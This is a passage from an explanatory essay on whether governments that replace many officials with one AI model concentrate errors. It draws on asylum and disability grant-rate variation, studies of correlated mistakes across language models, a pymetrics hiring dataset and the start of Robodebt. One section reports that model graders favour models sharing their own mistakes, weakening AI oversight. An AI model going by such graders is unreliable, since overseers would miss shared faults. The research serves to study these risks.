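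The loss occurs because the firms no longer get two opinions. Suppose the algorithm overrates one candidate and underrates another. The firm that hires first takes the overrated candidate, and its rival takes the next name on the same faulty list. With its own evaluator, the rival might have spotted the underrated candidate. By the same logic, a committee that needs to hire two people should choose its favourite, then meet again the next day and rank everyone else from scratch.

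The paradox arises only when the algorithm's advantage is small, because a much more accurate algorithm makes up for the lost second opinion. Even then, the losses can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' hires were worth about 4% less than if both had used humans. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. The premises can also fail. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing one makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

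### Agencies that do not compete

The paradox does not carry over to ordinary benefit claims, because the theorem depends on firms competing for the same candidates. When the Social Security Administration awards a woman a disability benefit, it doesn't stop another agency from giving her food assistance or use up a place that another claimant needed. Each agency judges each claim against a legal standard. The expected total number of errors is the sum of the agencies' expected errors, however strongly the errors are correlated. If the model is more accurate than each agency's officials, the expected total falls.

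The finding about firms can also apply to public bodies that choose from a common pool, such as two agencies recruiting from the same applicants or two research councils funding projects from the same field. If one team of inspectors visits the ten sites that a list ranks as most dangerous and another team visits the next ten, neither will reach a dangerous site that the list wrongly ranks as safe. Firms choose their own methods, whereas a central government can choose for all its agencies. It could order one team to make its own list, or it could make every team use the same one.

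Agencies that don't compete can still concentrate their errors on the same people. Suppose 1,000 people are each entitled to help from three programmes, and each programme wrongly refuses 10% of them. The programmes make 300 wrong refusals in total, whether they err independently or use copies of one model.

| Wrong refusals a person receives | People affected, independent programmes | People affected, copies of one model |
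|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

The shared model harms fewer people, 100 instead of 271, but it refuses all three benefits to each of them. Independent programmes would refuse all three to only one person. The shared model is worse if losing all three benefits is much more than three times as bad as losing one. That seems likely, since a person with two benefits can usually get by while she appeals for the third.

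*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes how models trained on the same data could all fail the same small group. If people with a rare condition make up one in a thousand claimants, a random training set of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Every model trained on that set may then reject them all. If three agencies train models on separate sets of that size, the chance that all three sets lack the group is 5%. This matters most for tools that agencies train or fine-tune on their own past cases, because general language models learn from far more text.

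### When one model is still the better choice

If harm is proportional to the number of errors, only the average error rate matters. A model that errs in 4.9% of cases on average is then better than officials who err in 5%, however correlated its errors are. A sufficiently accurate model is better even if harm grows faster than the number of errors. If officials err in 20% of cases, they make 200,000 errors in a million cases. The model described earlier would make 140,000 even if it turned out to be a bad version, so the government would still gain from the switch.

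The choice is harder when the officials are reasonably good and each additional error does more damage than the one before. Li and Hai show that correlation leaves the average unchanged but makes both very good and very bad results more likely. When harm accelerates, the very bad results add more harm than the very good ones prevent. If harm grows with the square of the number of errors, the model with an average error rate of 5% does 36% more expected harm than the 1,000 independent officials. If its spread stayed at 3 points, it would need to average about 4% to match them.

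Harm might rise faster than the number of errors because an agency can correct only so many. Suppose appeals staff can correct 60,000 errors a year. The officials make about 50,000, and the staff can correct them all. The model usually makes only 40,000, but it has a 10% chance of making 140,000, which would leave 80,000 people without a remedy. On average, the model would leave 8,000 errors uncorrected each year, compared with practically none for the officials.

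A more accurate model might not solve this. Suppose the government finds one that each year has a 90% chance of erring in 2% of cases and a 10% chance of erring in 12%. It makes 30,000 errors a year on average, 40% fewer than the officials. In a bad year it makes 120,000, and 60,000 people get no correction. A government that looked only at average accuracy would buy this model and leave an average of 6,000 more people a year with an uncorrected error.

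Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. If a single fault causes 140,000 wrong refusals, an agency that finds the fault can repair it once and reopen every affected case. To correct 50,000 unrelated mistakes, the agency has to find each one separately. The shared error could therefore be easier to correct, if somebody notices it.

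## Varied human judgment compared with uniform machine judgment

The gains and losses from replacing a government's officials with one model depend partly on how much those officials' decisions differ now. Researchers can rarely count officials' errors, because nobody has a list of the right answers. But they can measure disagreement, and in some programmes a claimant's chances depend heavily on which official handles the case.

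### How far officials differ on like cases

Some of the best evidence that officials' judgments vary comes from asylum, the protection a country gives to people who face persecution at home. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed US decisions from every level of the asylum system, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. They compared officials in the same office who had each decided many claims from the same country. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. In one regional asylum office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants and others approved as many as 68%. Grant rates also varied with the judge's gender and previous career.

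These gaps have persisted. According to *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), a report by TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes court data, one San Francisco judge denied 1.3% of claims over six years and a colleague denied 91.6%. Luck can't explain a gap this large, because TRAC counts only judges with at least 100 decisions, and if a judge's true denial rate were 50%, luck would typically move the figure by about five percentage points over 100 cases. The immigration courts say they assign cases at random within each court, although judges with specialised caseloads see a different mix. Comparing the two most extreme judges also overstates the typical difference, especially in a court as large as San Francisco's, where TRAC counted 50 judges.

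Disability claims show a similar pattern, which is why Taylor, in *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, described the asylum findings as déjà vu. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claimant's chance of an award could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on which administrative law judge heard the appeal, even after allowing for other differences between cases that the auditors could observe.

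A grant rate shows only how strict a judge is on average. Two judges who each grant half their cases might disagree about every case. To detect that, researchers give many people the same file, a method that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call a noise audit in their book *Noise* (2021). They ran one at an insurance company, where executives expected any two underwriters (the staff who price policies) to differ by about 10% on the same customer. The median difference was 55% for underwriters and 43% for the staff who value claims.

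The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. Only about half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall. The rest arose because judges reacted differently to particular cases, which comparing their average sentences would have missed. The asylum and disability figures therefore probably understate how much officials disagree.

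### Sunstein's case for algorithms

Most legal systems accept that officials should treat like cases alike. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues quote Robert Jackson, then the US attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant for a sentence to depend on the personality of the judge. They add that consistency is also practical, because people who can predict a ruling can often settle their dispute without fully litigating it.

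Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms meet this demand because they have no noise. Given the same inputs, an algorithm produces the same answer on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, in Miami and San Francisco. If its average error is no worse than the officials', removing the noise makes decisions more accurate as well as more equal. Opposite errors do not cancel out, because a refugee whom one judge wrongly sends home is not helped when another judge wrongly lets someone else stay.

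Algorithms may reduce bias too. Sunstein's example is bail, where a judge must decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues worked on an algorithm that predicts a defendant's risk. According to Blog of the APA's *the use of algorithms in society* (2023), the strictest judges could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, if they had jailed the riskiest defendants first. Judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge and did particularly badly with the highest-risk defendants.

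The bail algorithm's makers could check its predictions against what defendants did after release. A model drafting disability decisions usually can't be checked this way, because no later event establishes whether an applicant's pain was bad enough to meet the legal test. A model trained on old decisions therefore learns what officials decided, including their prejudices. Sunstein acknowledges this danger. According to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), he recommends weighing costs and benefits case by case and using an algorithm where it is less likely to err than a person. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepts most of Sunstein's theory but thinks that people who apply it need to pay more attention to the technical details and the evidence.

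Treating like cases alike also doesn't guarantee fair decisions. A model that refused every warehouse worker with a back injury would treat them all alike. Officials have to know which differences matter before they can say which cases are alike, and they can't learn that from consistency.

Some critics of the asylum lottery want to reduce the variation, not abolish it. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues asked for better training and more independent appeals but did not recommend quotas. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration law scholar, went further in response to their study and concluded that people must sometimes learn to live with inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Some evidence suggests that courts can narrow the gaps without automation. TRAC found that an earlier campaign by the immigration courts seemed to narrow them while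 it lasted, but that such gains can disappear when managers shift their attention.

### Uses of variation

Variation among human examiners limits how many people any one examiner's odd rule affects. If one disability examiner in a thousand ignores medical reports longer than ten pages, she harms few claimants, whereas the same quirk in a model used for every claim would harm every claimant with a long report.

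Disagreement can also reveal that a rule is unclear or wrong. The US Supreme Court often takes up a question because lower appeals courts have answered it differently. TRAC's figures are useful for the same reason. Since 2006, they have let immigration judges compare their denial rates with their colleagues'. If one model refused every claim of a certain type, the figures would look the same whether the law was clear or the model had misread it.

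Differences between officials also help an agency learn. If a lenient examiner approves applicants whom most of her colleagues would refuse, the agency can later find out how those people fared, which it could not do if every applicant like them were refused.

Some cases need judgment because lawmakers did not anticipate them. Eric Alston and William Lehr list three kinds in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In the first, social or technical change produces facts that lawmakers did not foresee. In the second, everyone agrees on the facts, but it is unclear whether they meet the legal standard. In the third, the judge has to weigh considerations that have no common scale. A disability rule written before people could work from home might raise all three problems for a claimant who can type for four hours a day, but only in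 bed.

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist's classic account of front-line officials, argues that police officers, teachers and welfare workers make policy through their daily decisions. Their work is too complicated to reduce to fixed instructions, and their managers can't watch them closely. But Lipsky also argued that officials with too many clients ration their time, favour people who are easy to help and fall back on stereotypes. His book supports leaving officials some discretion, but it also explains why so many governments want to remove it.

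Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how software changes officials' discretion in a 2002 article about Dutch student grants and traffic fines. In a *street-level bureaucracy*, officials deal with citizens and decide their cases. In a *screen-level bureaucracy*, officials still handle cases, but software structures their decisions. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and discretion moves to the lawyers, policy staff and programmers who turn the law into software. If a statute says "household" without defining it, a street-level official can consider the family in front of her, but a programmer has to pick a definition in advance for every family in the country. Bovens and Zouridis saw benefits in this, since software that applies a rule evenly leaves less room for favouritism. They also worried that rigid software would treat unusual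 cases badly and that people outside the agency would have little control over the software's designers.

Language models may ease the rigidity problem, because they can respond to facts that nobody listed in advance. But they make it harder to identify who exercised the discretion. A programmer who defined "household" at least knew that he was making a choice, and an auditor could read his code. If a model's weights determine what counts as a household, perhaps nobody at the agency knows there was a choice. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that the apparent neutrality of a model's legal analysis can hide choices from the decision-makers who use it. Every copy of the model could still treat the unusual family the same way, so the family could not find a more sympathetic office.

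### Creel and Hellman's algorithmic leviathan

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explain when an arbitrary rule in hiring or lending becomes a moral problem. They call a rule arbitrary if it does not serve the aims of whoever uses it. Models can easily learn such rules from accidents in their training data. One system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had instead learned to recognise the word "PORTABLE", which the hospital's mobile scanner printed on its images. Patients who needed the mobile scanner were more likely to have pneumonia.

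Creel and Hellman's first premise is that an arbitrary rejection by one employer does not in itself wrong the applicant. An employer who turns away a good candidate for a silly reason harms his own business, but he has no duty to the candidate to run it efficiently. He does wrong her if he discriminates by race or breaks a promise about how he will choose. Their second premise is that if many employers use the same tool, or tools trained on the same data, those tools will keep rejecting the same people. Their third is that shutting someone out of much of an important area of life, such as work or credit, harms her so seriously that it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule can't provide one, because it doesn't help the employers who apply it. Even a rule that does help them might not justify severe exclusion.

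Creel and Hellman conclude that the wrong lies in systemic exclusion, and they call a tool that causes it an *algorithmic leviathan*. Such a tool could pass the usual tests of fairness between groups and still reject the same individuals everywhere. Finding and correcting those individual errors would be difficult, because a tool that could identify the misclassified people would not have misclassified them. Creel and Hellman therefore prefer remedies that make decisions less uniform.

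Their first premise fails for most public benefits because, as they acknowledge, it applies only where nothing prescribes the criteria. A disabled worker who meets the legal test has a right to her benefit, so a single arbitrary refusal wrongs her even if every other office would approve her claim. This weakens the case for variety, because a thousand officials with one odd rule each may wrongly refuse as many claims as a shared model with one odd rule. The model is worse only because its wrongful refusals fall on fewer people.

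The argument also depends on the rejections coinciding, which may not happen if agencies ask different questions. If a model underrates back pain, a woman could lose her disability benefit without any effect on her housing application. Bommasani and colleagues' mixed results for shared base models also suggest that rejections may not coincide.

A third objection is that human judgment can be uniform too. A claimant from a despised minority may meet the same prejudice in every office, even if the officials have never met and share no software. A uniform model without that prejudice would improve her chances.

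### Officials who move together

Officials also share manuals, managers, training and political pressure. The bail judges, for example, tended to err in the same direction on the riskiest defendants.

US immigration judges work for the Justice Department, and the president can remove them. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that 279 immigration judges were fired or resigned over two fiscal years. There were 735 at the start of that period. According to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*, the administration removed judges with high grant rates and sought to replace them with temporary military judges and new permanent ones.

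The judges who stayed also changed. TRAC looked at 130 judges who decided asylum cases from fiscal 2021 through fiscal 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by an average of 33 percentage points. By June 2026 the courts were denying 94% of asylum claims. Fear of dismissal might explain some of this, but so might new policies and a different mix of cases. Grant rates had also begun falling under the previous president.

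A court can move sharply in one direction while its judges still disagree. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) found that grants fell from 38.2% to 19.2% of decisions in the year to August 2025, though judges still differed widely. An applicant could therefore face a general shift against her and still depend on luck for how far her own judge had shifted. Differences between judges shrink as denials approach 100%, because few judges still grant many applications.

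### Models in the place of judges

Researchers have begun to give models cases that human judges have already decided in experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal from a study of 31 US federal judges. The study had varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision fitted precedent (earlier rulings on similar questions). Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent did not. GPT-4o, like law students in the same experiment, was influenced by precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to act more like a human judge, and none worked.

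They then repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run on 61 federal judges. It concerned a car accident, and the judges had to decide which state's law applied. Wyoming uses a firm rule, the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, which Klerman and Spamann took to require the law of the state where both parties lived. The researchers also varied which party seemed more sympathetic, according to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a French press account. Another account, Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, gives these scores:

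| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |

Posner and Saran do not conclude from the judges' poor result, 52%, that they were careless. A loose standard gives judges room to avoid a result that seems unjust, so some of the "errors" may have been deliberate. In a 2026 lecture covered in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones*, Posner said some of the judges had made real legal and factual mistakes. He still doubted that the models' strictness was a virtue, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

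Strict application of the rules might suit many benefit claims. A claimant who meets a clear age or income requirement wants an official who applies it. But when the rule produces an absurd result, she needs an exception, and it is then worrying that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o's judgment in the war-crimes case. If several offices used GPT-4o, they might all refuse to make one.

These experiments also gave the models tidy facts and a narrow question, whereas a disability file may contain conflicting reports from three doctors. Models have done worse on a broader test, the exam that qualifies people to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that the several models tested did fairly well in preliminary tests, but none passed the exam itself.

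The table also shows that machine judgment can differ between models, even those from the same company. GPT-4.1 followed the law half the time, while GPT-5 always did. GPT-4.1's score does not necessarily mean that its judgments were inconsistent. If the cases were evenly split between the two states, a model that applied one state's approach to every case would score exactly 50%.

A single version of a model can also give different answers to the same case. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, notes that their verdicts can change with the wording of the prompt and the order of the candidates. If benefit decisions are similarly sensitive, two workers with the same injury might get different draft decisions because their medical reports came in a different order. Wording could do more systematic harm, because a model that responds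 worse to clumsy English would consistently disadvantage the claimants who write that way.

Model updates create another kind of inconsistency. An agency that switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 could have changed its answer in half of the car-accident cases overnight, although the law had not changed. The agency would treat claimants who applied in the same week alike, but it would treat those who applied before the switch differently from those who applied after it. Human offices usually change more gradually, as people leave and their replacements settle in. Even the immigration courts, where the government removed judges and most of those who stayed became stricter, took years to reach a denial rate of 94%.

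## How often different AI models make the same mistakes

An agency that doesn't want to depend on one model can buy a second from another vendor and compare their answers. The Air Force has promised its staff a "first, second and third opinion" for this reason. The second model helps only if it is right where the first is wrong. On exam questions, job applications and forecasts, models from different companies make the same mistakes more often than expected by chance, although researchers disagree about how much of this the models themselves cause.

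### When two models are both wrong

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, is the broadest of these tests. It uses answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same multiple-choice questions. One, run by the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Whenever two models both got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether the models had picked the same wrong answer.

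Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would match a third of the time. When both models were wrong, the average pair matched 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, which makes chance matches much rarer, but pairs still matched 42% of the time.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
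| Expected from random picking | 13% | 33% |
| Added if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture (basic design) | 7.6 points | not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5 points | 13.5 points |

Even unrelated models can be expected to choose the same wrong answer more often than if they picked at random, because people who write exams make some wrong answers tempting. Two students who had never met would often choose the same one. But tempting answers can hardly explain the results of the strangest pair on Helm, a Google model and one from a company called Writer. Both missed about 22% of all the questions, and on those they chose the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related, so an agency that bought both might have assumed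 their answers were independent.

The researchers also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, which made 1,800 pairs. They rated 450 of the pairs themselves and treated the gap between a model's rating and theirs as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation could come from oddities in the human ratings, because the researchers measured every model against the same ratings.

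### Why 60% agreement is not a beta of 60%

The Helm figure happens to equal the beta in the earlier example of three reviewers, but beta is a share of all the errors one reviewer makes, while the Helm figure is calculated only from questions that both models got wrong.

Suppose two models err independently, each on 10% of questions. Both are wrong on 1% of questions, and if their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, they give the same wrong answer on 0.6% of all questions. If instead beta, the share of each model's errors that come from a common cause, were 60%, that cause would make both models wrong on 6% of all questions.

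The Helm measure would be useless for many government decisions. If an agency can only approve or refuse a claim, two models that both get an eligible woman's claim wrong must both have refused it, so their wrong answers always match. The agency needs to know how often the second model errs on the cases that the first gets wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to measuring this. They started from an existing score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

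similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 90% of questions and err independently, they are both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity score of 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. Goel and colleagues refined the score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each answer.

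One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model's mistakes with those of models in the same group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions, the kind that agencies buy as assistants.

Better models may still share fewer errors in total, because each makes fewer. Suppose two older models each err in 20% of cases and the second repeats a quarter of the first one's errors. They are both wrong in 5% of cases. If two newer models each err in 5% of cases and the second repeats 60% of the first one's errors, they are both wrong in only 3%. The newer pair is safer, but its second model is a weaker check, because it catches 40% of the first one's errors instead of 75%.

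### Models that grade other models

Developers often use one model to grade another, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues tested this practice using the grader's own answers as the answer key. When both models choose the same wrong answer, the grader marks it correct. Graders therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. They underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a grader that gets a question wrong marks the right answer wrong.

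In a harder test, Goel and colleagues had nine graders decide, without an answer key, whether written answers from 39 models were correct. One grader, a large model from the Qwen family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rated a small Qwen model above a large model from Meta's Llama family, judging 71% of the Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of the Llama model's. But the small Qwen model did worse on multiple-choice versions of the questions, which the researchers could score against the true answers. It got 41% right, and the Llama model got 51%.

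All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Controlling for accuracy weakened the link, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65, but it held for every grader. An agency that used its current model to grade two drafting tools would be likely to pick the one that shared that model's faults, and an auditor who relied on a similar model could make the same mistake.

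Differences between models were also useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on examples labeled by small models. The larger model tended to improve more when the two models' mistakes had been less alike before this training, because the small model's labels then carried more information that the larger model lacked.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

In their 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues used the term *outcome homogenization* for cases where the same people get the same result everywhere. In the extreme case, called systemic exclusion, an applicant is rejected everywhere.

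Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. Up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model rated highest. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm drew its model at random from the 20 available, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter and exclude the other 75%. Using many models therefore excluded far fewer applicants than using one, but far more than independent choices would have.

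Not all of that 20% is a mistake. Some applicants don't suit the job, and 20 excellent recruiters would all turn them down.

Sharing a model looked better for workers in a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person. Workers who got jobs were happiest with them when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose from several offers. The firms did worst with a single shared model, as the theory in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* would suggest. They did best with the newest model from each AI company, even though those models were more alike than a random selection, so accuracy mattered more to them than variety. The workers' advantage wouldn't carry over to someone claiming disability benefits, who gains nothing from having several agencies compete for her.

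### Real applicants and one hiring vendor

The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as trust and willingness to take risks. The data covered 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The models were simple classifiers that either recommended an applicant or didn't. The paper counts the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants were unlikely to look beyond those recommended.

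Pymetrics usually trained a separate model for each role, using at least 50 of the employer's current staff as examples of success. But applicants could play its games only once every 330 days, so their scores carried over between employers. One bad session could hurt every application they made through Pymetrics for the next eleven months.

Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none of them. The average rejection rate was about 42%, so if the ten decisions were independent, only about one applicant in 6,000 would be rejected every time. This comparison is rough, since people who apply for ten jobs may choose stricter employers. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using the rejection rates of the jobs people had actually applied for. They found that more people were rejected for every job they applied for than independence predicts, regardless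 of the number of applications.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them, but people don't apply to every job. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs that attracted similar people, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

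For contrast, the researchers reanalysed a study by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. Those companies used a mixture of people and software from various vendors, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was almost exactly what would be expected if each company had decided independently.

This contrast is less convincing than it looks because Kline and his colleagues designed their fictional applicants to be equally appealing, whereas the real applicants presumably varied in ability. Independent human recruiters would also reject weak applicants more often than strong ones, and that alone would raise the number of applicants rejected by every recruiter above the researchers' comparison level. The researchers acknowledge that they had no outside measure of how good the applicants were.

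The study also found racial gaps that did not show up in the combined figures. US regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. No group fell below that threshold across all jobs combined, but Black applicants did in 10.6% of individual jobs, and those jobs received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes an earlier study of nine commercial systems for text, images and speech from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. In every area, the systems all succeeded or all failed together more often than the researchers expected. When one system improved, it mostly helped people whom a rival system already served correctly. In a test on 656 pictures of skin conditions, three models agreed more than expected on darker skin and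 slightly less than expected on lighter skin. Two dermatologists who judged the same pictures showed no such difference.

### Three models forecast the news

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three leading models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. All three tended to overestimate the chance that the event would happen.

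The average of three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 is about as steady as the average of 1.2 independent ones, according to the formula for averaging officials' errors (Spiro gives 1.3). An agency that paid for all three would gain little from averaging them instead of using just one.

The 0.77 correlation probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting 1 for yes and 0 for no, so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two people who knew nothing and answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro compares his result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but he took those from other research rather than calculating them on the same questions.

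The combined forecast of Metaculus users was much more accurate than any of the models. Spiro found no clear sign that it had moved towards the models' forecasts after ChatGPT appeared, though his test was too weak to rule out a small effect. Before ChatGPT, people had overestimated much the same kinds of event as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. Five areas are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that the models learned some of their errors from people. If so, buying from another vendor wouldn't remove those errors, because the vendors all train on human writing.

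### What independence would look like

All these studies compare real agreement with the agreement expected from independent judges, so their results depend on that expectation. Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters by reanalysing the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They applied it to every answer option separately, so it also allowed for tempting wrong answers. This removed much of the excess agreement and made some pairs of models seem slightly less alike than independent ones.

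Goel and colleagues considered whether question difficulty explained why better models resemble each other more. They decided it didn't, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Jo and colleagues instead asked how much, if at all, models resemble each other after accounting for each question's difficulty.

They also showed that their method can make shared weaknesses look like hard questions. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, even though they presumably share a lot of training data and design. The similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared when the researchers added models from other companies.

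More data of the same kind won't settle the dispute. Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible definition of independence can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend choosing a definition and explaining why, then checking whether the result holds under other reasonable definitions. On Helm, they could not tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method missed the similarity. On Hugging Face, they concluded that some real similarity remained, because the models fell into two clusters that seemed to depend on who had built them rather than on which subjects they were good at.

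When two models refuse a warehouse worker's claim, it makes no difference to her whether her case was hard or the models have the same weakness, but it matters to the agency because the remedies differ. If her medical records contradict each other, another examination might help, but a third model probably won't. If both models misread clumsy English, the agency needs a reader that understands it, which may have to be a person.

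### Training models to err differently

Cohen and colleagues asked whether one set of past cases could produce several accurate models that rarely all fail the same person. They proved that the answer depends on why a model fails.

Sometimes the training cases lack the necessary information. For example, a set of 1,000 might include nobody with a rare condition, and training more models on that set won't fix the gap. Only more data helps, but the risk falls quickly as cases are added. If one claimant in a thousand has the condition, a set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including nobody with it. That chance falls to 1% with about 4,600 cases and to 0.1% with about 6,900.

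In other cases the failure comes from random choices made during training, such as the model's starting weights. Training again with new random choices may then give the right answer. Cohen and colleagues proved that this works if the training method is *replicable*, meaning that a fresh set of cases rarely changes the prediction as long as the random choices stay the same. For k models trained on one set of cases:

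chance that all k fail a given person ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

Here q, which must be below one half, is the chance that a single model fails that person, and ρ is the highest chance that a fresh set of cases would change the prediction. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, the chance that three models all fail her is at most 0.8%. With these numbers, the guarantee holds for at least 90% of the sets of cases an agency might have drawn, so it may not hold for the set the agency has.

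A replicable method is chosen for its consistency, but it can also produce variety. The cases barely affect its answer, so most of the remaining variation comes from the random choices, which the agency can redo as often as it likes. But replicable training needs far more data than ordinary training, so Cohen and colleagues recommend giving each model a separate share of the cases unless the agency wants replicability for its own sake.

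Their proofs cover models that answer yes or no, such as one that flags claims for review. They leave for later research the case where each tool builds on weights a vendor has already trained, as at most agencies that use language models.

### Government files and newer models

None of these tests used a government caseload. An exam question has one right answer and a few wrong ones, whereas a disability file may run to hundreds of pages, and the agency may never learn whether its decision was right. Two models could also reject the same claim for different reasons, which comparing their final answers would not reveal.

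The models are also old. The newest ones in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* date from late 2024, and the hiring data end in 2022. If models have kept becoming more similar, the ones agencies buy now could be more alike than any in these tests. But they are also much more accurate, so they may still share fewer errors in total.

An agency could test for shared mistakes by giving the same few thousand closed files to two models and several of its own officials, then counting how often each pair got the same file wrong. Without the officials, the agency couldn't tell whether two models share more mistakes than two people would.

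## Automated government systems that repeated one error thousands of times

Government software was repeating errors long before governments had language models. Fairly simple systems helped to ruin thousands of people in Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Britain, often over money they had never owed. Programmers wrote most of the rules these systems followed, although the Dutch tax authority also used a small model that learned from past cases. The four cases show how a shared error spreads through a caseload and how officials react to complaints, but not how often a language model would err, since none of the systems used one.

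### Robodebt and the averaged income

In July 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services launched a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. People on unemployment or student benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. The department compared these reports with the annual figures that employers had sent to the tax office. When the two did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. If they gave no details, it averaged the employer's figure over the year and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

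Averaging works only for people with steady earnings. Suppose, with invented rates, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and a claimant loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. A shop assistant works for half the year, earning $1,600 a fortnight, and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives $500 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. She earned $20,800 over the year, an average of $800 a fortnight.

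| Each fortnight | While working | While unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
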